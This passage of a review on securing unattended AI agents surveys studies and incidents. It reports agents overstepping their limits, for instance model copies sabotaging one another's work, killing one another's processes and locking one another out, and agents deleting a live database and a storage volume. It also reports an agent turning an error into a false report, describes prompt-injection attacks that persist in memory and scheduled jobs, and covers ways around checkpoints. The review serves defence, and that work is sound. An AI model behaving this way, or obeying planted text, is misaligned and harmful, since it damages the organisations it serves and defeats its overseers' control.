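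The results probably differ from those in *Agents of Chaos* because of the set-up. Szeider's software started the next cycle whatever the agent did, and the agent had instructions to choose its own activity. Shapira and colleagues' agents could wait for a person to tell them what to do next. Szeider's agents could only store notes and message an operator, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done with a shell or a company mailbox. It does suggest that an agent running on a heartbeat with a vague instruction may invent work, and that the work may change when the organisation switches models. A checklist that permits the agent to do nothing seems safer.

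Developers have also published successful examples of unattended work. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session that started automatically after the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. The agent chose tasks from its built-in routines for inspection and self-improvement. A policy allowed it to write reports, build tools and do reversible maintenance, but prohibited payments, external publishing and destructive changes. *Springdrift* (2026) covers a 23-day deployment of one agent with persistent memory and a scheduler. The agent was in use on 19 of those days and produced 494 log entries. It once answered an email by drawing on a conversation from that morning in a different channel, without being told to connect the two.

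These examples show that long unattended operation can go well. Like the failures in *Agents of Chaos*, they can't show how common such outcomes are, particularly since the developers chose which examples to describe. The memory that helped *Springdrift*'s agent answer the email could also carry a mistake from one channel to another.

### Failures that went unnoticed for weeks

Failures in an unattended agent can go unnoticed for weeks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines a personal assistant built on OpenClaw, with about 40 scheduled jobs, that was in daily use rather than part of a laboratory experiment. Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something went wrong while the automatic checks reported no problems. The incidents lasted from 13 hours to 60 days before anyone noticed. Although the system had 4,286 automated tests, about 70% of the incidents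 were caught by a person reading its output.

In one incident, Wu had written, tested and registered a new daily job, but nobody had added it to the computer's scheduler. The job never ran, so there was no log to show a failure. Wu then built a program that regularly compares the register with the actual schedule. It can catch registered jobs that aren't scheduled, as happened here, and scheduled jobs that aren't registered.

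In another incident, the agent wrote "task complete" notes in HEARTBEAT.md, the old heartbeat checklist, apparently treating it as an ordinary file. The notes caused the model to answer every message with the code for "nothing to report", which the software then removed, so the user received no replies for 13 hours even though every component was working as designed. A notepad has since replaced that file, but an agent can still rewrite it.

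A failed job can also produce a convincing report. In one case, an error message got into the material for a nightly summary, and the model turned it into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened (Hugging Face is a website for sharing AI models). The system sent this to the user as a normal digest. An organisation that checks only that a report arrives each morning would have counted that run as a success.

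Wu also tested the checks by deliberately introducing the faults they were supposed to catch. This exposed 67 checks that had been running empty code for months and passing every time. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and concluded that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them, but that in 13 of them, new checks would block at least half of the problem if it happened again. Automatic checks therefore seem better at preventing known failures from recurring than at finding new ones.

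Wu's sample includes only failures that the automatic checks had missed, so it can't show how well those checks work overall. It also comes from one system with one owner. Wu and Claude, which helped to build the system and draft the paper, classified the incidents without an independent reviewer. The sample still shows that faults can last for weeks on a system with far more checks than most personal assistants are likely to have.

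### Tests with newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the four looping attempts with newer models. The closest evidence is Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which describes experiments on groups of agents.

In one experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to co-ordinate. They started background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the programs made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Like Ash's scripts, these programs did the waiting for the agents and kept running without them, but here they also interfered with each other.

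In a second experiment, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language. The copies started with no information about one another. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. Copies of every model it tested began sabotaging one another's work. Some wrote scripts that repeatedly found and shut down the others' processes, and some locked the others out of the machine.

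Newer models were much better at ending the conflict. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (the model that Doug and Mira used), most episodes ended by force or did not end at all. With the later Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although in some, one agent had first locked out the others. In many episodes that ended well, the agents removed their harmful scripts and asked for a person to intervene.

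The repeated episodes allow a fair comparison between models, which *Agents of Chaos* can't provide. Anthropic was testing its own models and has an interest in showing that they improve, but it also published many unflattering results. The experiment shows how two teams could cause trouble without either making an obvious mistake, if each gives an agent reasonable instructions and access to the same server. A register that lists each agent's scope can reveal the overlap in advance. The experiment doesn't measure how often agents in a real organisation receive conflicting tasks.

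### Planted instructions that act in later runs

Text left over from a run can also cause trouble. In another *Agents of Chaos* case, an agent's memory linked to a document that an outsider could edit, and the outsider's later changes affected how the agent behaved.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, tested this kind of persistence with 101 simulated attack tasks and five models. Once a planted instruction was in an agent's memory or its list of scheduled tasks, it could keep affecting later runs without further contact from the attacker. The effect did not consistently decline over five later runs. As with a mistaken note in a job's notepad, starting each run with an empty conversation did not help. Models differed greatly in how often they stored such an instruction, so a result for one model is a poor guide to another.

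False information can also persist, even if it contains no instruction. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, found that claims an OpenClaw agent read during a heartbeat could enter its memory and influence what it later did for its user, who might never have seen the source. They tested a January 2026 version, but the cause they identify, running the heartbeat in the user's main conversation, is still the default.

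Deleting a suspicious email or closing the conversation in which an agent read it may therefore leave the harmful text in place. Before restarting the agent, someone needs to inspect its stored notes, its scheduled jobs, the processes still running on its machine and any outside documents it consults.

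## Ways to limit what an agent can reach, spend and repeat: theory and system design

Engineers worked out how to limit a program's access long before AI agents existed. Two of their ideas, least privilege and the confused deputy, explain many of the failures described so far, and most designs for controlling agents build on them.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight principles for secure design, including least privilege, which they apply to both users and programs. They illustrate divided authority with an airline booking clerk who can make a reservation, or cancel one for a passenger whose name the clerk can supply, but can't print the passenger list. Police who want the list have to ask a manager. Least privilege limits the damage from a mistake. It also shortens any investigation,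 because fewer programs could have misused a given permission.

A program can do harm even when all its permissions are justified. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The compiler used its own permission to overwrite the records, which the user had no authority to do.

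The compiler was a deputy because it acted for someone else. It was confused because it held authority from both the user and the company and could not specify which it was using at each step. Hardy notes that the code for writing debugging output was correct at first but became dangerous when his colleagues widened the compiler's permissions. The same can happen to an agent when someone adds a tool. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments without any change to its code.

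Their example of a confused agent starts with a user who asks for a summary of the invoices in an inbox. One email contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes this instruction to a sub-agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user had given it permission only to read. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so the payment system accepts the request. Cline's issue sorter was in a similar position, since it took instructions from strangers and had shell access supplied by the company. An agent is harder to fix than Tymshare's compiler because its instructions are mixed in with ordinary text, whereas the compiler received the file name as a separate input.

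Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler. The invoice agent would similarly hold a reference that lets it read one inbox, instead of a general login. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that enforces this approach from the user's request through to the final tool.

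### Five levels at which to cut an agent's permissions

Surapani and colleagues identify five levels at which least privilege can apply to an agent. The table shows how each one applies to the invented agent that chases late payments.

| Level | Possible limit | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | The agent sees only invoice search and email | Issuing a refund |
| Each call | It can send an email only after finding an overdue invoice | Writing to customers who owe nothing |
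| Arguments | The recipient must be the address on that invoice | Sending customer data to a stranger |
| Data returned | The search returns names, amounts and due dates, but no bank details | Leaking bank details, which the model never receives |
| Sub-agents | A sub-agent that drafts the wording gets no email tool | Sending a draft that nobody has checked |

Hiding tools is the easiest of these to set up, but it does little if one of the remaining tools is a shell that can run any command. Limits on arguments are more precise, though someone has to write a rule for each tool. They can also let a harmful message through, because an email to the right customer may still contain another customer's data.

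Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that a system refuse access unless a rule allows it. They reason that people quickly notice a mistaken rule that blocks legitimate work but may not notice one that allows too much. By contrast, if a person creates a scheduled job in OpenClaw without listing its tools, the job can use all of them.

Tight limits can also block useful work. Surapani and colleagues argue that tests of such limits should measure wrongly refused actions and delays as well as prevented attacks. Some controlled experiments have begun to do this.

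### Four identities for an unattended agent

If an agent deletes a customer's record overnight, the identity it used affects what the company can find out and how easily it can stop the agent.

| Identity | Attribution | Expiry | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's credential | The log names the person, who may have been asleep | Often lasts until the person leaves or changes the password | May lock the person out too |
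| A shared service account | The log names an account that several programs use | Often has no end date | Stops every program that uses the account |
| The agent's own identity | The log names the agent, but not necessarily the person it was working for | Can be a few minutes, with automatic renewal | Stops only that agent |
| A delegated token that names both agent and person | The log can name both | Can match the expected length of the task | Can end the agent's work for one person and leave the rest alone |

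Giving an agent a person's login, as makers do in Copilot Studio, is now common. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes this as a habit that security staff have opposed since the first passwords.

A separate identity helps less if the agent proves it with a permanent key, because anyone who copies the key can use it. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, the identity service observes which program is running and where, then issues a credential that lasts for minutes. The service cuts off an agent by no longer issuing it new credentials. A token can also be tied to a second secret that stays with the program, so that a thief who has only the token can't use it. This would have made the stolen Drift tokens much less useful, unless the intruders had also taken the second secret.

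A delegated token gives the best record, but it has drawbacks for scheduled work. The person isn't there at night to approve a new token, so the company must issue a long-lasting one or let software renew it automatically. Either choice creates standing access. The token's scope may also be too broad. Surapani and colleagues give the example of `email.send`, a permission that doesn't specify who may receive the email or which task it is for.

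An agent that works for a whole department, such as the one that chases late payments, is probably best given its own identity and a named owner in the register. A delegated token is better for an agent that reads individual employees' files, because the agent's access should never exceed that of the person it is helping.

### Checks at start-up and checks on every call

Many systems check an agent's authority once, when it connects to a tool or receives a token, and then accept its calls until the token expires. Saltzer and Schroeder's stricter rule, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. A token stores the result of an earlier check. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of reusing such results to save time, because someone has to update them whenever permissions change.

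A single check at the start is a particular problem for agents because nobody knows at that point which calls the model will make. Surapani and colleagues add that authority can go out of date during a run, so a call that was acceptable as the first step may not be as the fiftieth. For example, an agent might have permission to send a folder of contracts to an outside lawyer. If someone then adds a confidential merger document to the folder, the agent's token is still valid, but the original approval didn't cover that document.

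The harness can pass every call through a checkpoint like the one in Oswal and Cadeddu's system. The checkpoint compares the agent's identity, the operation and its arguments with a set of rules. It would come just before `run_tool` in the pseudocode near the start.

A checkpoint near the model has access to the task and the earlier steps, but an agent with a shell may find a way around it. A checkpoint at the database is much harder to avoid, but it may receive only a valid credential and a request to delete a row. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several checks along the route from the model to the database. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that manage company servers. To prevent agents from bypassing the checks, the design lets them connect only to the model and a gateway that checks their actions. The server system then checks any change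 again.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026) goes further, describing a design in which the model never receives any credentials. The model can only propose an action, and a separate program carries it out after receiving a signed token for that exact action, with an expiry time and a cost limit. An agent could still find keys elsewhere, as the PocketOS agent did in an unrelated file, so a company would also need to remove such keys or block the agent's direct access to other services.

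Developers can also train models to ignore planted instructions, or add filters to detect them. These methods reduce the number of successful attacks, but a small failure rate adds up when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose 2% of malicious emails get past an agent's defences and each attempt is independent. An attacker who sends one before every half-hourly heartbeat gets 48 attempts a day, and has about a 62% chance of succeeding at least once in that day (1 − 0.98^48). A checkpoint that refuses all payments to new accounts would stop every such payment that goes through it.

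Checking every call delays each action, and someone has to decide what happens when the checkpoint fails. If agents can continue without it, their calls go unchecked during the failure. Oswal and Cadeddu's design instead refuses every action, so a fault in one component can halt all of a company's agents.

### Harmless permissions that combine

Two permissions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can read salary files and send email outside the company can leak the salaries. Checking each call alone would miss this, so the checkpoint has to take the agent's earlier actions into account. Surapani and colleagues propose, among other measures, that an agent that has read untrusted text should need fresh authorisation before it changes or sends anything. An agent running at night could instead save a draft for someone to review.

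Risky combinations of permissions are harder to spot when different agents hold them. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes an agent that can't open sensitive data but can approve another agent's access to it. Someone reviewing either agent's permissions alone might find nothing wrong. Parisel proposes supplementing least privilege with "least autonomy", which covers what an agent could bring about together with the agents it can influence, as well as what it can do directly.

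Parisel's method starts by drawing the company as a tree, with departments as branches and individual resources as leaves. The distance between two different resources depends on the smallest unit that contains both:

```
distance = sensitivity × 2^-(2D + 1)
```

D is the depth of that unit in the tree, which is 0 for the whole company and 1 for a department. Sensitivity ranges from 1 to 2. Two resources in different departments are therefore between 0.5 and 1 apart, and two in the same department are between 0.125 and 0.25 apart. Sensitivity changes a score within each range, but a pair in the same department always scores lower than a pair from different departments.

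The method then draws an arrow from one agent to another if they can interact and their distance score reaches the company's chosen threshold. Two agents can interact if the first can write to something the second reads, or if they can message each other. Suppose a finance agent can write to a payments file and a shared folder, and an engineering agent can read the shared folder and the company's source code. They can interact through the shared folder. The score is the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. Here the payments file and the source code are in different departments, so the score is at least 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, the pair gets an arrow, and someone should consider whether both agents need that folder.

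This helps a company decide where to look before it switches its agents on. As Parisel says, an arrow doesn't show that any information has passed between two agents or that either has misused its access. The method treats every messaging link as two-way, which is sensible because a reply can influence the agent that asked. But in a company where most agents can message one another, this could produce too many arrows to review.

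Organisational distance is also an imperfect measure of risk. One finance agent might add new suppliers while another approves payments to them, a combination that could allow fraud. If both work only with finance resources, they score at most 0.25, and a threshold of 0.4 could miss them. A company should therefore also list the pairs of duties it already keeps separate for employees and check that its agents don't combine them.

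### Run budgets and expiry dates

A narrow permission can still cause harm if an agent uses it thousands of times. A run budget sets a fixed limit on the time, tool calls, tokens or money an agent can use. The principle is old. Saltzer and Schroeder mention passwords that expire after a certain date or number of uses, so that a stolen one is useful for less time.

Limits on tool calls are easier to enforce than limits on tokens. *Agent Contracts* (2026) explains that software can count tool calls exactly and refuse the next one, but gets a model call's token count only when the call ends. A token budget can therefore block later calls, but it can't stop a single large call from exceeding it. If ten sub-agents call the model at the same moment, all ten could go over. A program can reduce this overshoot by reserving tokens before each call. The overall cap in *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) includes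 tokens committed to calls still in progress.

The software around the model has to enforce the budget. Telling the model how much remains may encourage it to use less, but it can ignore the message. The software also has to keep its count of what the agent has used when the agent crashes. If the count resets each time, an agent that repeatedly crashes and restarts effectively has no budget. *Bounded Autonomy* ties each allowance to the piece of work, so an agent can't get another by retrying, restarting or changing its name.

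*Springdrift*, the system behind the 23-day deployment described earlier, limits its scheduled work to 20 autonomous cycles and 500,000 tokens per hour by default. Once it reaches either limit, it skips further jobs until the hour is up. A cycle is everything the agent does in response to one input. The cycle limit takes effect first if cycles average fewer than 25,000 tokens, and the token limit does if they average more. A half-hourly heartbeat would use only two of the 20 cycles.

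Over a 60-hour weekend, these defaults still allow 1,200 cycles and 30 million tokens, which would cost $150 at the $5 per million tokens assumed earlier. One cycle can include many tool calls, so a company that worries about emails or deletions needs a separate limit on those. Skipping jobs is also risky, because a runaway task could use up the hour's allowance and block an important job.

A limit on the number of actions doesn't help if one action is enough to do serious harm, as when the PocketOS agent deleted a storage volume. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes a ceiling on the consequences of any single action that an agent takes without a person's approval, however confident the agent is. It also proposes a ceiling on the total consequences of such actions over a period. For example, an agent allowed to issue refunds of up to $50 without approval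 could still pay out $5,000 in 100 refunds, but a daily limit of $500 would stop it after ten refunds of $50.

An expiry date ends a permission even if nobody remembers to remove it. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), every permission has an expiry time, and an agent can't extend it by delegating the permission to a sub-agent. If the agent has three hours left, the sub-agent gets three hours at most. Long-running work requires repeated renewals, each of which appears in the log. Renewal is useful only if it checks something, such as whether the agent's owner still works at the organisation. If software automatically renews every permission without a check, the agent in effect has permanent access.

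### Stop switches and the worst case

A stop switch has to work while an agent is running. Oswal and Cadeddu's checkpoint reads the switch before authorising each action, so an administrator who turns the agent off blocks its next action. They warn that this lookup must be fast, because it delays every action and because operators hesitate to use a slow switch.

The switch can't recall an email or halt a deletion that another system has already begun. It also can't stop a background program that avoids the checkpoint, such as the two scripts that Ash left running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that an agent that is shutting down should send its sub-agents a shutdown message, but a parent that crashes first may never send it. The framework therefore also limits agents' lifespans, so that orphaned ones stop by themselves, and caps the number of sub-agents and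 the resources they can use.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause problems. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that withdrawing access to a file while someone is using it may badly disrupt that person's work, but that waiting for them to finish may be unacceptable if the file is sensitive. A log of completed actions makes it less disruptive to stop an agent immediately. Without one, an agent stopped after sending half of its reminders might send those again when it restarts.

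A company can estimate the most that a runaway agent could do from two numbers:

```
worst-case calls = calls per hour × hours until stopped
```

Suppose an agent normally needs fewer than 500 calls a day. At 8 pm on Friday, a fault causes it to make 40 calls every 15 minutes, or 160 an hour. Nobody notices until 8 am on Monday, 60 hours later, by which time it has made 9,600 calls.

A cap of 500 calls in any rolling 24-hour period reduces this to 1,500 at most, because sixty hours fit within three such periods. If the cap reset at midnight instead, the agent could make 500 calls on each of Friday, Saturday, Sunday and Monday, or 2,000 in total.

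| Controls | Calls before discovery | Calls after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| No cap; the agent's token remains valid for another hour | 9,600 | Up to 160 |
| No cap; a stop switch checked on every call | 9,600 | None, once someone uses the switch |
| Rolling cap of 500 calls per 24 hours; stop switch checked on every call | At most 1,500 | None, once someone uses the switch |

In this example, the cap prevents 8,100 calls, whereas the stop switch prevents at most 160 because almost all the damage happens while nobody is looking. The cap can also raise an alarm when the agent reaches 500 calls, three hours after the fault begins. If somebody then stops the agent before the next day's allowance starts, the total stays at 500 calls.

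The switch becomes more important when someone is watching or when each call does more harm. The formula also treats every call alike, although 500 searches are usually less serious than 500 deletions. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* addresses this by setting a separate limit on changes, in addition to the limit on all tool calls.

### Autonomy levels and human approval

A company can choose an option between banning an agent and letting it do everything alone. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (deVadoss, 2026) defines five levels of autonomy. The right-hand column shows what each level could mean for the late-payments agent overnight.

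| Level | What the agent may do | Example overnight |
|---|---|---|
| L0: observe | Read, summarise and explain | List the overdue invoices |
| L1: draft | Write recommendations or drafts for a person to carry out | Write reminders for an employee to send |
| L2: prepare | Set up an action for a person to approve | Queue the reminders, ready to send |
| L3: bounded execute | Take low-risk or reversible actions within rules and a budget | Send standard reminders to known addresses |
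| L4: high-autonomy execute | Carry out high-impact work, with explicit acceptance of the risk and constant monitoring | Suspend a customer's account |

The first three levels suit scheduled agents well because the agent can work at night and a person can decide in the morning. Limits matter most at L3 and above, where the agent changes things while nobody is present.

deVadoss proposes recording an agent's level in a contract that also lists its tools, scopes, rate limits and the situations that require approval. A single level per agent can be too crude, however. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* sets the level by the type of action and the place where it happens. An agent can read anywhere without asking. It can make changes freely in a development system, but needs approval to make them in the live one. Deletions need approval during development, and the live system refuses them altogether.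 If Replit had applied such rules in July 2025, the agent could not have deleted Lemkin's live database, whatever it made of the code freeze.

Approval works only if the person can see what they are approving. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes an approval step that shows the reviewer the requester's identity, the reason for the request, the exact arguments and a preview of the change. Each approval covers one call and expires. OpenClaw's "Always allow" option instead extends one approval to later runs.

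People who receive too many approval requests tend to stop reading them. NIST compares this with attacks in which criminals send repeated login prompts to someone's phone until the person taps "approve". If a company has 20 agents that each make 30 requests a day, and a careful review takes 30 seconds, reviewing them all would take someone five hours a day. That person would probably start to approve requests without checking them, and the company's records would show human oversight even though little had taken place.

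Surapani and colleagues would keep approval for high-risk actions, such as payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders. This makes sense for most agents, but the late-payments agent's whole job is to message outsiders. Its owner could instead approve the wording and the rule for choosing recipients once, then require approval only for exceptions. NIST describes a similar idea, in which a person approves a "flight plan" for a series of actions.

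At night there may be nobody to approve an agent's request, so the agent has to wait, give up or go ahead without approval. Going ahead makes the approval step pointless. Waiting is usually safest, but a request made at two in the morning may be out of date by eight, for instance because the customer has since paid. *Insuring Every Action* handles this by recording the information behind each decision. If that information changes before the action happens, the token becomes invalid and the system has to reconsider. A company could also pay someone to be on call, but this is worthwhile only if waiting until morning would be costly.

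### Whether existing identity standards are enough

Two publications from the same week in August 2026 differ on how much of this companies need to build from scratch. In the NIST post, Fisher and Galluzzo argue that most of the problems, including shared logins, permanent keys and broad permissions, are decades old. Companies can already issue short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens with standards such as OAuth. Fisher and Galluzzo accept that the standards must develop further, but want new systems to build on them.

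Oswal and Cadeddu argue that companies need a further layer that makes decisions while the agent is running. They think existing systems work well for the people and programs they were designed for, but that agents differ because they may exist for only one task, a model chooses their actions, and anyone who can call a model can create one. An identity system can identify the program requesting a payment, but it can't determine whether the payment is acceptable. They add that even a perfectly aligned agent, one whose model reliably does what its developers intend, would need such limits, because its authority comes from the company that deploys it.

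The point about short-lived agents is weaker for the agents discussed here. An agent on a heartbeat may run for months, much like an ordinary service, which leaves plenty of time to register it and give it an identity. The argument about chosen actions applies fully, since the model can do something different at each heartbeat.

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Oswal and Cadeddu build their identity system on an existing method for identifying programs. NIST points to newer standards that let a program request permission for one specific transaction or ask an outside checkpoint for a decision. These standards would provide part of the layer that Oswal and Cadeddu want. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether the agent's identity and permissions are enough to judge an action, or whether information about the task and the earlier steps is also needed.

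Today's identity systems probably fall short here. Surapani and colleagues examined the controls that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer for agents in their clouds. These can restrict the types of tool an agent uses, but they don't record which user's task justifies a call or whether the call is safe given what the agent has just read. In a comment under the NIST post, a reader similarly objects that each authorisation can be valid while the agent drifts away from what the person originally approved. NIST had also treated the matter as open, since Booth and colleagues had asked the public in February how existing standards might need to change for agents.

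But simpler measures would have prevented most of the incidents described earlier. Narrower tokens and separate storage would have protected PocketOS's data and Cline's publishing credentials. The gym booking is a better example for Oswal and Cadeddu, because the assistant apparently had valid access. Even so, a simple rule in the gym's own software would have prevented it.

Companies may also lack the older controls that Fisher and Galluzzo recommend. In its March reply to NIST, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, said that agents expect more detailed answers from identity systems than the systems organisations have put in place can give. A runtime layer wouldn't remove the need for that basic work. Oswal and Cadeddu's version also requires an extra component beside each agent.

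A company with limited time should probably start by replacing shared and permanent credentials, narrowing agents' permissions and capping repetition. It can then check every call made by agents that can make payments, delete data or contact outsiders, because a permitted but mistaken action by one of these agents could do the most harm.

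## Does narrowing permissions to the task work? Controlled experiments

Narrowing an agent's permissions can leave it with access it doesn't need or remove access it needs. Two ratios measure these errors.

```
excess access  = permissions granted but not needed / permissions granted
missing access = permissions needed but not granted / permissions needed
```

Suppose the late-payments agent needs four permissions: to search invoices, read customers' replies, look up addresses and send email. Its service account has ten permissions, including all of these except address lookup. Excess access is therefore 70% (7 of the 10 granted) and missing access is 25% (1 of the 4 needed). Removing the seven unneeded permissions cuts excess access to zero, but the agent still can't do its job. Granting all 15 permissions that the company's systems offer cuts missing access to zero but raises excess access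 to 73% (11 of 15). Either error is easy to eliminate if the other is ignored, so an experiment has to report both.

Which permissions a task needs can be unclear, because several may each be enough for the same action. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes a case from Microsoft's documentation where either of two permissions is enough. Neither covers everything the other does, and Microsoft rates them as equally privileged. A test that accepts only one of them would count choosing the other as two errors, an excess permission and a missing one.

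### An experiment with 600 office tasks

Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, built a test set of 600 tasks for a fictional software company with six departments. A language model wrote the tasks without seeing the list of 15 permissions, which included reading a database and sending email outside the company. In a separate step, a model labelled each task with the smallest set of permissions it needed.

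Noyan proposes granting a permission only if it passes three checks. First, it must be within the maximum allowed for the agent's role, which here means its department. Second, a classifier, a model that reads the task and predicts which permissions it needs, must include it. Third, granting it must not break rules, drawn from company policy, against risky combinations such as reading a database and making web requests. An engineering agent asked to summarise a wiki page would get permission only to read the wiki, although its department is allowed twelve other tools.

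Noyan first set the ceilings by reading the company's policy. In 46 cases, a department's ceiling left out a permission that a plausible task needed. Finance staff, for example, needed the issue tracker. After Noyan widened some ceilings and clarified the policy, three cases remained. Careful readers can also misjudge which permissions a single task needs. A reviewer independently labelled 60 of the tasks and disagreed with the model on 20 permissions or sets of permissions. After checking again, the reviewer attributed ten of the disagreements to human error and eight to the model, and could not resolve the other two.

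In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) then trained a classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. The classifier was a version of RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough to run on a company's own hardware. For comparison, Noyan also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, with six worked examples in its prompt, and a simple method based on word frequencies.

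| Classifier | Tasks with at least one unneeded permission | Tasks missing at least one needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |

Unlike the two ratios above, these figures count tasks, so a task that lost one of four needed permissions counts the same as one that lost all four.

Noyan also measured how much risk each source removed, giving each permission one to three points according to the damage it could do. The 15 permissions total 31 points. The department ceiling alone removed 27.9% of these points, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. The measure can overstate the benefit because it also counts the removal of permissions that the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

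Noyan's averages allow an estimate of excess access, weighted by the same points. With only the department-based ceiling, a task held 22.35 points of permissions, of which roughly 80% were unneeded. Adding the classifier, which reads the task, at a slightly stricter setting reduced this to 4.85 points, of which about 0.53, or around 11%, were unneeded.

But 23% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for real use: fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a needed permission, and precision (the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the 15 types) should be at least 0.90. No setting of either RoBERTa or Haiku met both conditions. The strictest RoBERTa setting reached a precision of 0.941 but left 27% of tasks without a permission they needed. Haiku's loosest setting lowered that share to 10%, but its precision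 was 0.697.

The rules against risky combinations made no measurable difference while the RoBERTa classifier was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan then tested them without the classifier, as if an attacker had got round it. The rules reduced three departments' permission ceilings by 11.5 to 13.6%, but blocked 6 to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission from a forbidden pair and lost it because the ceiling also included the other. Noyan suggests enforcing the rules only when an agent tries to use both permissions, but has not tested this.

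### Tests under attack

All 600 of Noyan's tasks are legitimate, so the results can't show whether narrowing stops attacks. Three other systems have results on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent tasks such as paying a bill and plants hostile instructions in the data the agent's tools return.

In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) enforced the limits with seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system). Mathematical proofs show that seL4 enforces its access rules, but they don't cover the set-up in this experiment. An agent could call a function only if it held a capability for that function, much as Hardy proposed in 1988. For each task, Alhindi granted exactly the functions in AgentDojo's reference solution. This design kept excess and missing access close to zero, so the experiment is a best case.

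*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits both which tools an agent can call and which arguments it can pass to them. For example, a rule can let the agent send Slack messages to Alice but to nobody else. A language model writes the first rules from the user's task and revises them as the agent learns more. A separate program checks whether each revision narrows or widens the agent's permissions. Revisions that narrow them take effect at once, but those that widen them need approval.

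*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that authorises individual operations. If a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account, Chase's server calculates the expected payment itself. If Citi reports a balance of $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi, but not $101, or $100 to anyone else. Citi signs the balance it reports, so a hijacked agent can't replace it with a false one.

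| System | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alhindi | AgentDojo, two of its four groups of tasks | 48% before narrowing, 7% after | Completed tasks fell from 68% to 58% without an attack, and from 46% to 43% under attack |
| Shi and colleagues | AgentDojo | 39.9% before, 1.0% after | Completion held up; 6% of rule changes needed approval |
| Shi and colleagues | ASB, another security benchmark | 70.3% before, 3.9% after | Completion held up |
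| Sharma and colleagues | 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo | None of 634 hostile calls | 71 tasks ran without a question to the user; all 100 did once the team had made the wording specific |

Narrowing clearly reduced successful attacks in these tests. Readers can't use the table to rank the systems, though, because they were tested with different models and task sets. Alhindi used only GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model. Sharma and colleagues wrote their hostile calls themselves, changing amounts and recipients or calling tools the task didn't involve. An attacker who studied their system might therefore find an attack they hadn't tried.

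The attacks that got past Alhindi's limits all used functions that the task needed. In about half of them, the agent had a payment function to pay a bill and used it to pay the attacker. Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that made every call an attack required. The kernel stopped 73% of these attacks. The other 27% used only functions that the task needed, so removing any of those functions would also have blocked the task. Limiting the arguments that the agent can pass to these functions would help, which is probably one reason Shi and colleagues got a lower figure.

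The fall in completed tasks from 68% to 58% could be due to chance, since Alhindi had only 37 tasks without an attack. Narrowing permissions could also have caused it, because a model sometimes calls a function that the reference solution doesn't use and may not recover when the kernel blocks the call.

Approval is the main obstacle to using the other two systems overnight. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The list shows that the task needs Slack, so the agent's permissions have to widen after it reads the email. Their system can refuse all such requests, approve them all or send them to a person. Refusing them all would stop the agent from completing the list, while approving them all would let a planted instruction widen its access. A person may be asleep when the request arrives, or may approve it without looking closely.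 *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Software could decide instead, but *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an Anthropic classifier that missed 17% of the 52 actions in a test set in which an agent had overstepped.

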